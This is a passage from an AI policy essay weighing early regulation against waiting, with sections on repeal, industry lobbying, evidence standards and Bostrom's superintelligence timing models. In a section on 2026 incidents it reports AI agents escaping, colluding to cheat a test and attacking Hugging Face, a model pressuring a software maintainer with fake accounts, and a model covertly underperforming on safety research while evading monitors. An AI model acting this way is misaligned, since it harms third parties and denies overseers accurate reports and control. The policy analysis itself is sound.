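| Harm is likelier to come soon (*h* = 0.2) | 20 | 10 | Act |
| Repeal is easier (*h* = 0.05, *s* = 0.1) | 5 | 2.8 | Act |
| Repeal is easier, but the rule prevents only 40 percent of the harm | 2 | 2.8 | Wait |

From the starting values, the government should act if *h* rises above 10 percent or *s* falls below about 22 percent. Two people can therefore agree about how dangerous AI is and still disagree about a bill, because only one of them expects harm within a few years or trusts the legislature to repeal its mistakes. The last row supports the gradualists' complaint about bad drafting, because easy repeal does not make a weak rule worth passing.

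The inequality leaves out a good deal. It includes the harm from a rule that is hard to repeal only when the danger is unreal, but a badly aimed law can also block a better one when the danger is real. It omits the value of rules that produce information, such as incident reporting, and the harm from rules that prevent people from learning by using AI. It treats regulation as a yes-or-no choice, although a government can start with a light duty and add to it. The harm that delay does to people whom AI might have cured or enriched appears only as part of *c* and *K*. The inequality also assumes that a government that waits will still be able to act once the danger is clear.

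### How easily governments undo AI rules

The value of *s* depends partly on the kind of rule. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) compares how four leading AI frameworks can change. President Biden's 2023 order was easy to undo because President Trump could revoke it on his own. The American standards agency NIST calls its voluntary risk framework a "living document" and reviews it regularly. China labelled its 2023 rules on generative AI interim, and a draft AI law that might replace them began to circulate the next year.

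The EU's AI Act is the hardest of the four frameworks to undo. Kolt and colleagues expect the Act itself to be difficult to amend, though officials can change some key provisions and adjust others through technical standards and a code of practice. None of the frameworks specifies what evidence should lead to a change. It is unclear, for example, what the EU would need to learn before removing a use of AI from its high-risk list. Kolt and colleagues don't necessarily consider this a defect, because rules that try to anticipate every case have limits of their own. But it means a company burdened by an unnecessary rule cannot know what it would have to prove to get it changed.

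Four frameworks, all adopted since 2023 and one never binding, are far too few to yield a general repeal rate. They do suggest that a government has some control over *s* through its choice of legal form, and it can lower *s* further with a sunset clause. But a rule that is easy to repeal is just as easy to repeal when it is still needed. Biden's reporting duties were easy to undo, and supporters of urgency think repealing them was the mistake.

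### An industry that outgrows its regulator

Rinehart's option to regulate later is valuable only if the government can still use it. In *Regulating AI*, the Stanford political economist Steven Callander (2025) argues that the government may not be able to. He describes a race between policymakers, who are learning which rules AI needs, and an industry that gains political power as it grows. His argument has three steps and does not use a formal model.

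1. Policymakers learn most of what they need to know about AI by seeing how people use it, so they learn only as the industry grows.
2. As the industry grows, it gains more employees, more money, more public sympathy and a presence in more electoral districts, and can use them to influence politicians.
3. By the time policymakers know which rules are best, the industry may be strong enough to block them.

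Callander points to the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections. He also expects the first AI companies to lobby for standards that suit their own technical approach. Later companies would then copy that approach to avoid a political fight, and other ways of building AI would go unexplored.

If he is right, *h* in the worked example is too low, because it covers only the period before the evidence arrives. Suppose there is also a 20 percent chance that the industry will then block any rule, and, if it does, a 50 percent chance that a real danger eventually strikes. The total chance of harm is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.145. The expected harm prevented rises from 5 to 14.5, which exceeds the cost of 10, so the government should act now.

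The same political power could also lower *s*, since an industry that can block a good rule can presumably get a bad one repealed. That would further strengthen the case for early action, but large companies may defend rules that keep out their competitors. The early rules most likely to survive might therefore be the ones gradualists fear most.

Congress has not passed a general safety law, which fits Callander's account, but the FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that the industry has not yet outgrown every regulator.

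Callander would have the legislature give authority over AI to an independent agency, preferably a new one, before the industry becomes too strong, rather than guess at detailed limits. He asks how different finance might look if the United States had created its consumer finance regulator before the abuses of the 2000s. He would also separate parts of the industry so that the richest companies were not also the ones with the most employees and the most popular products. The agency proposal resembles the plan to build capacity, but the agency would need its legal powers early as well as its experts, because the industry could later block the vote to grant those powers.

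### When the cost of delay multiplies

Kolt and colleagues give a different reason to doubt that governments can wait safely. They regard AI as part of a complex system, in which many parts interact and a small failure can spread. They argue that when a risk spreads quickly and exponentially, the losses from delay are often multiplicative, while those from early action are often linear.

Suppose a fault has affected ten AI agents and the number doubles every day. An operator who responds after one day has 20 agents to repair, and one who responds after ten days has 10,240. A precaution with a fixed daily cost is only ten times as expensive over ten days as over one. Kolt and colleagues compare responding early to closing borders in a pandemic, which works best before anyone has complete information and may be useless later. The usual assumption that the case for regulation strengthens as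 evidence accumulates can therefore be wrong.

They would let regulators act on incomplete evidence when the danger could spread in this way. For instance, if early safety test results showed a dangerous ability, a regulator might tighten its standards before the final results. They limit the argument to certain cases and think AI systems with few connections to others probably pose less severe risks. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice does harm each time someone relies on it, but the harm doesn't double by itself.

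The harm from early action can also compound, because a rule that slows research can slow the later research that would have built on it. A legislature that takes three years to pass a law could not respond in time to a fault that doubles every day, even if the legislature started immediately. The argument therefore supports giving an agency the power to act quickly more than it supports passing any particular limit now.

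### Could a pause be lifted?

*s* and *K* matter more for a pause than for any other measure. If a pause became permanent, *K* would include everything that advanced AI might have contributed. If *K* is 1,000, equal to the loss from the catastrophe, and *h* is still 0.2, acting beats waiting only if the chance that the pause becomes permanent is below about 2 percent. For someone who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the danger is real, the limit is about 20 percent.

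Grace thinks a halted industry is unlikely to stay halted for an extremely long time. She compares people who worry about this to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames, in case they can never get warm again. She argues that people will not forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She also sees no reason to trust the present generation with the decision more than later ones. Some of the strongest advocates of a halt do not want it to be permanent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that they would consider it "a great tragedy" if humanity never created minds smarter than its own.

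*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (wolajacy, 2026), a pseudonymous essay from 30 November on the forum LessWrong, takes the opposite view. It attributes AI progress to Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computer chips, and to rapid growth in investment. Investment depends on momentum, the cost of borrowing and market confidence, which fell in November during the crisis over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The essay argues that a pause would break the momentum and probably bring on an "AI winter", a long period in which money and interest dry up, leaving only Moore's law to drive progress. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and would accept that risk to avoid a pause.

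The argument about investment is plausible, but it gives more reason to expect a slow restart than a permanent stop. AI research has recovered from two winters, one in the 1970s and another that began in the late 1980s. Cheaper chips would also reduce the cost of a restart. If the price of computing halved every two and a half years, a training run that costs $10 billion today would cost $625 million in ten years. Investors who had lost money once might still hesitate, but far more companies and governments could afford to try.

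Grace's argument also has a gap, because people may remember that AI is valuable and still be unable to agree on when it has become safe enough. They could then keep extending a pause, as Bostrom fears. Scientists ended their 1974 moratorium on some genetic research within about a year, after agreeing on precautions for the experiments, but people have not yet agreed on what would make superintelligence safe.

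The design of a pause affects both dangers. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause by a single company that would end if other developers did not join it. The company would move its researchers to safety work and products, so it would keep its staff and could still earn money. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, also wants an early pause, but development would resume, as slowly as possible, if negotiations with China failed.

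Those conditions deal with a pause that others don't join, but they don't settle how to end a successful one. A halt under MIRI's draft treaty would be especially hard to reverse because, if the treaty's limits on chip research worked, computing would not become cheap enough to make up for the lost investment.

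## Will clear evidence arrive in time?

Postponing a rule makes sense only if the government learns something useful before the harm occurs. Some dangers may give no early signs. Even when there are signs, the first people to see them usually work for AI companies, and officials may hear about them late or do nothing.

### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench ineffective measures, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report makes no policy recommendations. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers.

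In February 2026 the report estimated that AI agents could reliably finish programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. A study that took a year to design, run and publish would have described agents about a third as capable, on this measure, as those on sale when it came out. The leading agents can now finish much longer tasks.

Testing models before release should shorten the delay, but Bengio and colleagues find that reliable tests have become harder to run. Models more often detect that they are being tested, and they exploit loopholes in the scoring, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. Results may be inconclusive even when models do neither. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

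### What counts as enough evidence

Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and sixteen colleagues argued in 2024 that "highly committal" policies should require strong evidence of the risks they address. Developing the argument in 2025, Bommasani and an overlapping group noted that standards of evidence differ between fields. Health officials usually want randomised trials or data on patients, while economic officials also accept forecasts from theoretical models. The choice of standard matters a great deal for AI because researchers can model an AI takeover but can't run a trial of one.

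They also want governments to focus on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with older tools such as search engines. A chatbot adds little risk by repeating a recipe from a library book, but it could add a lot by working out why a beginner's experiment failed and how to fix it.

This group judges that AI already causes harm through scams, sexual images made without consent, unreliable answers, bias and breaches of privacy. It finds only partial evidence for the risks of AI-assisted biological attacks, large job losses and loss of control, and experts disagree widely about them. The group still wants governments to encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more about their safety practices, track harm after release, and protect outside researchers, who can lose their accounts or face legal action for testing a model's safeguards. It also favours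 defences that would be useful even if AI added nothing to the threat, such as better cybersecurity.

This approach is sensible for risks that build up through small cases. Officials can study early frauds, for example, to learn what later ones will look like. It works less well for loss of control, because evidence that meets a high standard might not arrive until the disaster happens.

### Why the record may mislead

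Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied to the 2024 article in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They agree that evidence is essential but think the existing evidence is biased, so a government that relies on it will neglect some risks.

One reason clear evidence may arrive late is that companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a search assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the technical and managerial decisions that had caused it, so other developers could not learn from them. Industry also pays for much of the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023.

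Another cause is that an unprecedented harm has no record to study. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth in 1986. The earlier successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings, although they were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe. If each launch had carried a 10 percent risk of disaster, the chance of nine successes in a row would still have been 0.9⁹, or about 39 percent. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a risk is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05, and no society will get that many trials of superintelligence.

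A commentary in UnHerd (2026) mistakenly took comfort from humanity's survival of plagues, floods, ice ages and nuclear bombs. Anyone able to look back on such dangers must belong to a species that survived them, however great the risk was. None of those dangers could plan, either, as an advanced AI might.

Casper and colleagues also describe how industries have used demands for proof to gain time. They quote three unattributed statements, each asking for better evidence before anyone acts, and invite readers to guess the subject of each. A cancer doctor made one to Congress in 1965 about tobacco, the physicist Fred Singer wrote another in 1990 against action on climate change, and members of Congress wrote the third in 2024 against California's SB 1047. S. J. Green, who headed research at British American Tobacco and helped run its campaign of delay, later said that "a demand for scientific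 proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

The comparison with tobacco companies is fair as a warning about motives, but it does not show that the critics of AI laws are wrong. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking caused lung cancer, so the tobacco companies were disputing evidence that existed. Nobody has comparable evidence about an AI takeover. Honest and paid sceptics can use the same words, so a better way to tell them apart is by whether they support measures that would produce the missing evidence. Tobacco companies hid their research, whereas Bommasani's group wants AI companies to publish theirs. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 17 signatories of the 2024 article had business ties that it did not list, though the 2025 version did disclose such ties.

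### Rules that produce evidence

The most useful part of the reply is its distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason not to postpone process rules, because those rules give a government the information it lacks.

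They list 15 policies that would produce evidence without assuming that any particular danger is real. The middle column of this table gives five of them. For comparison, the last column gives an invented substantive rule on each subject.

| Subject | Process rule | Substantive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Developers register them with the government, even if they stay inside the company | Developers may not train models above a certain size |
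| Dangerous abilities | An independent assessor reports on the model and on how much access the developer allowed | Developers may not release a model that fails the assessment |
| Security | Developers describe their protections in general terms | Developers must meet a fixed standard |
| Shutdown | Developers document whether they have a procedure for switching a system off | Developers must switch it off when an agency orders them to |
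| Accidents | Developers promptly report serious incidents | Developers must stop using a system after a serious incident |

The distinction also changes the argument about computing thresholds. A threshold that tracks danger badly is a serious defect in a ban because it stops harmless work. In a registration rule, it only makes a few companies fill in an unnecessary form. Casper and colleagues call that burden practically negligible next to the risks. This is convincing for registration, but less so for independent assessments, which could be expensive for a small firm.

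Compulsory records could also correct a bad incentive. Lawyers often advise companies to be careful about putting dangers in writing, since an opponent could use the document in court. A company that investigates a risk thoroughly may therefore be worse off than one that never looks. If the law required every developer to keep such records and let courts compare them, careless work would carry more legal risk than thorough work. When Casper and colleagues compared countries in February 2025, they found nine of the 15 policies fully in place in the EU and only one, a national AI institute, in the United States. California and New York have since adopted several of the others.

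Casper and colleagues argue that if process rules do lead to heavier ones, it will be because the information gathered under them persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy should not need protection from its own knowledge. They are right when the information is representative, but one alarming incident report could frighten a legislature into passing a law that a thousand routine reports would not have justified.

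### If any fear can become law

Gradualists want a demanding standard of proof mainly because a government that acts without evidence has to choose between fears in some other way. Suppose one legislator wants to ban open models because terrorists might use them, and another wants to require them because a single company might otherwise control AI. Each can describe a catastrophe without being able to show that it is likely. If describing a catastrophe is enough to justify a law, the law will follow whoever tells the more frightening story or has better access to ministers.

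The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their book *AI Snake Oil* that estimates of the risk from human-level AI are not meaningful, because there are no past cases to check them against. They conclude that governments should not act on speculative numbers. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, would leave existing law unchanged until researchers understand what risks AI adds to those of ordinary computer systems.

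These objections are much stronger against a ban than against a register. Suspicion may be enough to justify making a company report what it is building, but a prison sentence of up to 20 years, as in the American bill to ban superintelligence, requires much stronger evidence. The advocates of process rules already accept this, so the disagreement is about licences, pauses and bans.

Waiting for undeniable proof could lead to the hasty laws that gradualists fear. In *Going faster will only slow AI down* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist John Thornhill warns that without stronger safeguards, a disaster could set off a furious public backlash and regulatory overreaction. Gradualists therefore have a reason to want modest laws before a disaster happens.

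### How governments answered the warnings of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #78*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety. Hugging Face, the victim, had therefore warned the public before OpenAI or any regulator did. Anthropic's models had also escaped from internal tests and hacked companies.

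In this case the evidence arrived in time, but OpenAI failed to recognise it. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) describes what the research groups METR and Redwood Research found when they investigated. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI was running separately had worked together through a message board to cheat on a test, and about 700 of them took part in the attack to try to get the answers. An OpenAI team had noticed an agent using the message board in late May, about seven weeks before Hugging Face's announcement.

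Investigators were also fortunate that the agents left a detailed written record. Thompson (2026) notes in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* that the agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages about what they were doing and often wrote out their reasoning step by step. Systems that wrote less would have been much harder to investigate. Even so, Jackson and Ford found the limits of the inquiry more frightening than its results.

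American politicians reacted quickly by their own standards.

- In August, 51 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic for explanations and called for hearings, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*.
- That month the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most capable models but did not publish it, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #79*.
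- On 10 September the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, which Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) describes separate demands for information from senators of both parties.
- On 30 September Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI".
- By mid-October the White House had its nonbinding accord with industry, a presidential task force had told companies to report incidents, and the FTC had sent its subpoenas.

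The hearing showed why this activity had not produced a law. Hawley said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to testify. Hawley wanted developers to pay for the damage their systems cause, while the law professor Paul Ohm thought existing laws might offer some remedies. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would give China the lead. The day before the hearing, a campaign group had sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, asking a court to bar the company's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

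Within three months, two branches of the American government had asked many questions, but Congress had imposed no new duty. Gradualists can regard this response as proportionate, since the damage was small and existing powers proved useful. But the incidents were about as clear as a warning can be without serious harm, and advocates of urgency can reasonably ask what evidence would move Congress if these did not.

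In July, during a hacking test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm. It then repeated the scenario and published its findings in October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that the target was a real and unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also wrote more often that they were in a test, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

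In the British case, the government learned about the danger directly because it employed people who could run and repeat the test. This is good evidence for building this kind of capacity. Officials investigated and published an account, from which other researchers learned something, but they placed no obligation on any developer.

OpenAI reported the third warning on 4 November, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse on some safety research without saying so. On matched programming tasks, it completed about 10 percent of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research and about 16 percent when OpenAI described it as research on making AI more capable. The company's monitors mostly missed the difference, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

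This finding matters for every plan to wait for better evidence. If developers rely on AI for safety research and the AI quietly does it badly, they may wrongly conclude that a safeguard is impossible or that a danger is absent. Only a month has passed since the report, so it is too early to judge the response. Companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December, and these auditors could look for such behaviour, but the accord predates OpenAI's announcement.

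### Irving's case for acting on unanswered questions

Geoffrey Irving is chief scientist of Resolution and previously held the same post at the UK AI Security Institute. In his TIME essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent, though he does not claim precision. He expects people's actions over the next two to ten years to decide the outcome. His estimate reflects several basic disputes about the future and safety of AI. He wants a pause now because he doesn't expect anyone to resolve these disputes until it is too late to change course.

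Irving told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the right moment to slow down had already passed and that there was no point in calculating it exactly. He thought one developer would find it hard to slow down alone, but that it might be enough for fewer than ten people to agree.

Unresolved disputes do not by themselves imply a 50 percent risk of extinction. Suppose there are three independent questions, each with even odds of a bad answer. The risk is 12.5 percent if all three answers must be bad for everyone to die, and 87.5 percent if one bad answer is enough. The estimate therefore depends on how the questions combine, which is also disputed. Irving's practical conclusion still holds, because hardly anyone would accept even a 12.5 percent chance of extinction for the sake of a few years' progress.

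A harder problem is that if nobody can answer the questions without building the system, a pause only postpones the same gamble. A pause helps if researchers can learn enough in the meantime from theory and from today's models. The institute's repeated tests are one example of useful work that needs no stronger model, though they also showed how ambiguous the results can be.

### Sharp's criticism of the September alarm

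In early September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction. According to Thompson, dozens of politicians around the world called for new rules in the days that followed. The commentator Andrew Sharp thought the reaction absurd. In *Some of All Fears*, Sharp (2026) calls the fears of AI leaders "vague and unfalsifiable" and says the leaders don't deserve the deference people give to scientific authorities. He argues that they have financial and social interests of their own and talk mostly to one another.

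Sharp considers the Hugging Face incident interesting but overdramatised, with very limited consequences. He also points out that in 2019 Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, was among the researchers who thought GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and that the model now looks harmless. Above all, he objects to the assumption that people will be powerless to respond. He notes that launching a nuclear weapon takes several people, and that most large companies and financial institutions keep offline backups.

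The last point is the most valuable because anyone can check it. An inspector, for example, can find out whether a bank's backups are offline. The charge of unfalsifiability is fair against a bare estimate that AI has a 10 to 25 percent chance of causing catastrophe. It is less fair against Amodei's warning in September, quoted by Sharp, that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the internet. Tests on an isolated network could count against that warning, but a year without such an attack would not refute it, because it is about what agents could do.

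Sharp's use of the Hugging Face incident is weaker. A warning differs from a disaster because its damage is limited, so someone who discounts every such incident will never recognize a warning.

### What would change each side's mind

Gradualists mostly ask for evidence of danger. Casado wants to see what AI adds to the risks of existing computer systems. The members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 objected that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties or harmful weapons from advanced models. An experiment in which beginners got much further towards making a weapon with AI than with a search engine would address both concerns. Dean Ball has already changed his position once, when new reasoning models helped persuade him to support SB 53. Sharp can imagine agents that escape and roam the internet, but he doubts that they would have malicious aims or that people would be unable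 to stop them. His reasoning implies that he ought to worry about escaped agents that had malicious aims and that nobody could shut down.

Supporters of urgency ask for evidence of safety. Joe Carlsmith would let a developer proceed once a neutral party had certified a detailed safety case. Irving's argument would lose much of its force if researchers settled the basic disputes, for example by showing that people can reliably control a system more intelligent than themselves. Casper and colleagues ask for less. They would require disclosure regardless of the evidence, then use what is disclosed to decide whether to impose heavier rules.

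The two sides disagree about who bears the burden of proof, so an ambiguous result changes neither side's position. After Anthropic's inconclusive biology tests, a gradualist could keep waiting and an advocate of urgency could keep demanding a halt. Bommasani's group suggests agreeing in advance which finding leads to which response, as a conditional rule does. People who disagree about when the evidence will come can still agree to this, provided they also decide what to do if the test is inconclusive.

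## What delay costs, and who bears it

A government can delay its own rules by waiting for better evidence, or delay AI by ordering a halt. These two kinds of delay harm different groups.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that unregulated AI has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone, and that a law would remove a tenth of that danger. Each year without the law then adds 0.1 percentage points of risk, or 8 million expected deaths among eight billion people, and the risk falls equally on young and old, rich and poor. Now suppose that a safe superintelligence could cure most diseases, and that a government holds it back for a year. About 60 million people die every year, most of them old or ill, and the cures would have saved many of those who died during the delay.

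Delays to AI and delays to its regulation can occur separately. A legislature can pass an incident-reporting law this month or argue about it for three years without changing when any cure arrives. The moral dispute is mostly about delaying AI, and it matters most for pauses and bans.

### A risky operation

The best-known case against long delays is "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence", by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has warned about extinction from AI for more than two decades. Critics of AI often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, while Bostrom compares it to surgery for severe heart disease. The operation could kill the patient at once, but the disease will eventually do so anyway, and the danger grows every day.

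His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

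(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent. The limit depends heavily on the size of the prize. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent.

When readers objected, Bostrom replied that it would be highly misleading to conclude that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. He included the model because some opponents of AI had suggested that much smaller risks would shorten people's lives on average. The model is a fair answer to them, but it has little bearing on a temporary pause, and even Yudkowsky and Soares do not want a permanent one.

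### How long to wait

A patient can also postpone an operation until surgeons get better at it. In Bostrom's timing model, everyone faces a 2.5 percent yearly risk of death before the launch, equivalent to 40 years of remaining life. Safety research reduces the risk of a disastrous launch by a fixed fraction each year. The table lists some of the waits that maximise the expected years of life of people alive today.

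| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the starting risk is high and safety research progresses at a moderate pace. If research is very fast, a short wait achieves most of what a long one would. If it is very slow, people die during the wait and the launch becomes hardly any safer.

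The results also depend on how people value future life. With a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is eight months. If people care 3 percent less about each successive year, the wait grows to 2.6 years because distant centuries count for less. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, they should launch at once. If each extra year of life is worth a little less to someone who already has many, the wait is 1.1 years.

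Bostrom's more realistic model favors developing the system quickly and pausing once it is ready, before deploying it, an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The model assumes that safety research speeds up once the system exists, because researchers can then study it directly and use it to help them. The risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for about four months and 25 percent for the next year, and much more slowly after that. If the system is five years away and research cuts the risk by 5 percent a year until then, the best pause is about nine months for a risk today of 20 percent, and 1.3 years for a risk of 50 percent.

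Many of his results are exactly 1.3 years, which is when the model's period of fast research ends. The short pause therefore depends largely on a guess about how research will go. The guess is reasonable, but it could be too optimistic if the system quietly does poor safety research, as GPT-6 Astra did.

In a further version, developers test the system as they go, and a more dangerous system is more likely to fail each test. The best plan is then to launch after enough good results rather than on a fixed date. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average extinction risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another, it shortens the wait by two years. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge will act on the results.

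### A simplified calculation

A simplified version of the model makes it easier to see what determines the answer. It counts only whether someone, or something, survives to a safe launch, and ignores how long or how good life is afterwards. Let *P* be the risk of a disastrous launch, *g* the fraction by which that risk falls each year, and *m* the background risk, meaning the yearly chance of death or catastrophe from other causes.

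Waiting another year lowers the launch risk by *g* × *P*. It also costs *m* × (1 − *P*), the chance of dying in the meantime and missing a launch that would have gone well. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the two are equal, at

*P* = *m* / (*m* + *g*).

Start with a risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year.

| Background risk | What it measures | Launch when risk reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
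| 2.5% a year | Bostrom's estimate for an average person alive today | 20% | None |
| 0.75% a year | Today's actual death rate | 7% | About 10 years |
| 0.1% a year | Chance that a catastrophe other than AI ends civilisation | 1% | About 30 years |

The two lower figures come from Carlsmith, who thinks Bostrom's 2.5 percent is significantly too high but has not fully worked out why their figures differ. The likely reason is that Bostrom spreads deaths evenly over time. People have roughly 40 years left on average, but relatively few of them will die in the next ten. A rate of 2.5 percent would mean 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people, while Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only 62 million a year.

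Today's death rate is the better figure to use for a delay of a few years. It becomes too low over several decades, because the people now alive will age, and accounting for this would shorten the ten-year wait slightly. Using the corrected figure changes the advice from launching immediately to waiting most of a decade, even for someone who shares all of Bostrom's values.

The choice between 0.75 and 0.1 percent is a moral one. Someone who uses the higher figure treats each death before the launch as the loss of everything that person could have had, while someone who uses the lower figure cares about whether humanity reaches a safe launch, whoever is alive to see it. In this example, a 30-year wait raises civilisation's chance of reaching a safe launch from 80 to 96 percent. But at least a fifth of the people alive today would die during the wait, losing their own chance of a much longer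 life so that the launch would be safer for everyone else.

### People who do not exist yet

On a person-affecting view, what matters is only what happens to particular people, in this case those already alive. On an impersonal view, people who will exist only if humanity survives matter too. Bostrom takes the person-affecting view in his paper and leaves the impersonal one for later work. Carlsmith thinks leaving out future people when the whole future is at risk would be "a morally glaring omission".

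Bostrom once emphasised the case for caution. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he argued that each year of delay in settling other star systems prevents an enormous number of possible lives. But because galaxies last for billions of years, he calculated that a utilitarian should accept a delay of over 10 million years to cut the risk of permanent ruin by one percentage point. The two papers don't contradict each other, because their arguments are based on the interests of different people.

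Even a little concern for future people can justify a much longer delay. One reader reran Bostrom's timing model assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for all later generations. In one case, this increased the wait from eight months to 11 years. Those who made the sacrifice would still expect to live about 1,000 years.

Concern for the future does not justify waiting indefinitely, because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could destroy civilisation in the meantime. Carlsmith estimates that another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He finds it easy to believe that each year of delay would achieve this for several years, though perhaps not for decades, and he criticises campaigners who would demand something like a formal proof of safety. In the simplified example, reducing the risk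 to one in 10,000 would take about 72 years. Civilisation's overall chance of survival would then be about 93 percent, compared with 96 percent if AI were launched after 30 years.

The background risk to civilisation may also change. If AI makes biological weapons easier to build and that risk rises to 0.5 percent a year, the best wait falls from 30 years to about 14. Narrower AI systems could instead lengthen the best wait by improving medicine or pandemic defences before superintelligence is built. Bostrom agrees that an effective treatment for ageing would justify much longer delays. So a pause that allowed medical AI to continue would do less harm than one that stopped all AI development, although Carlsmith suspects narrow systems would provide fewer of the benefits than their advocates hope.

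In the online discussion of the paper, Oliver Habryka objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a faint hope of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live. He had already said, in answer to an earlier comment, that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as a complete ethics. He sees it as one part of a "moral parliament", in which several moral views are given weight, and he thinks it worth working out what each one implies.

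That is probably true of governments, but it doesn't show that they are right. People's views don't fit either theory neatly. In a 2019 survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, most people did not think extinction was uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that killed most of humanity, but many more did when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences. Someone can care more about living relatives than about distant descendants and still think extinction would be a disaster beyond the deaths it involved.

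### The old, the sick and the poor

People alive today also have different interests in how long to wait. In the simplified example, a healthy 20-year-old has such a low risk of death that their best wait is more than 20 years, even allowing for ageing. Someone with a 10 percent chance of dying within the year should want a launch at any risk below 50 percent.

Many philosophers and some economists are prioritarians, who hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom thinks this view strengthens the case for speed. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from a failed launch of advanced AI and more to gain from a successful one, and many of them would die before the odds improved. If policy gives their interests extra weight, the best launch date is earlier.

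One reply is that the old have already had a full life, so the young have a stronger claim. On this view, a death at 30 is tragic in a way that a death at 90 is not, and a reckless launch would deprive the young of decades they could otherwise expect. Bostrom accepts that this view would lead to significantly longer delays, but he rejects it. He thinks people undervalue the later years because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but it doesn't show that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to do so.

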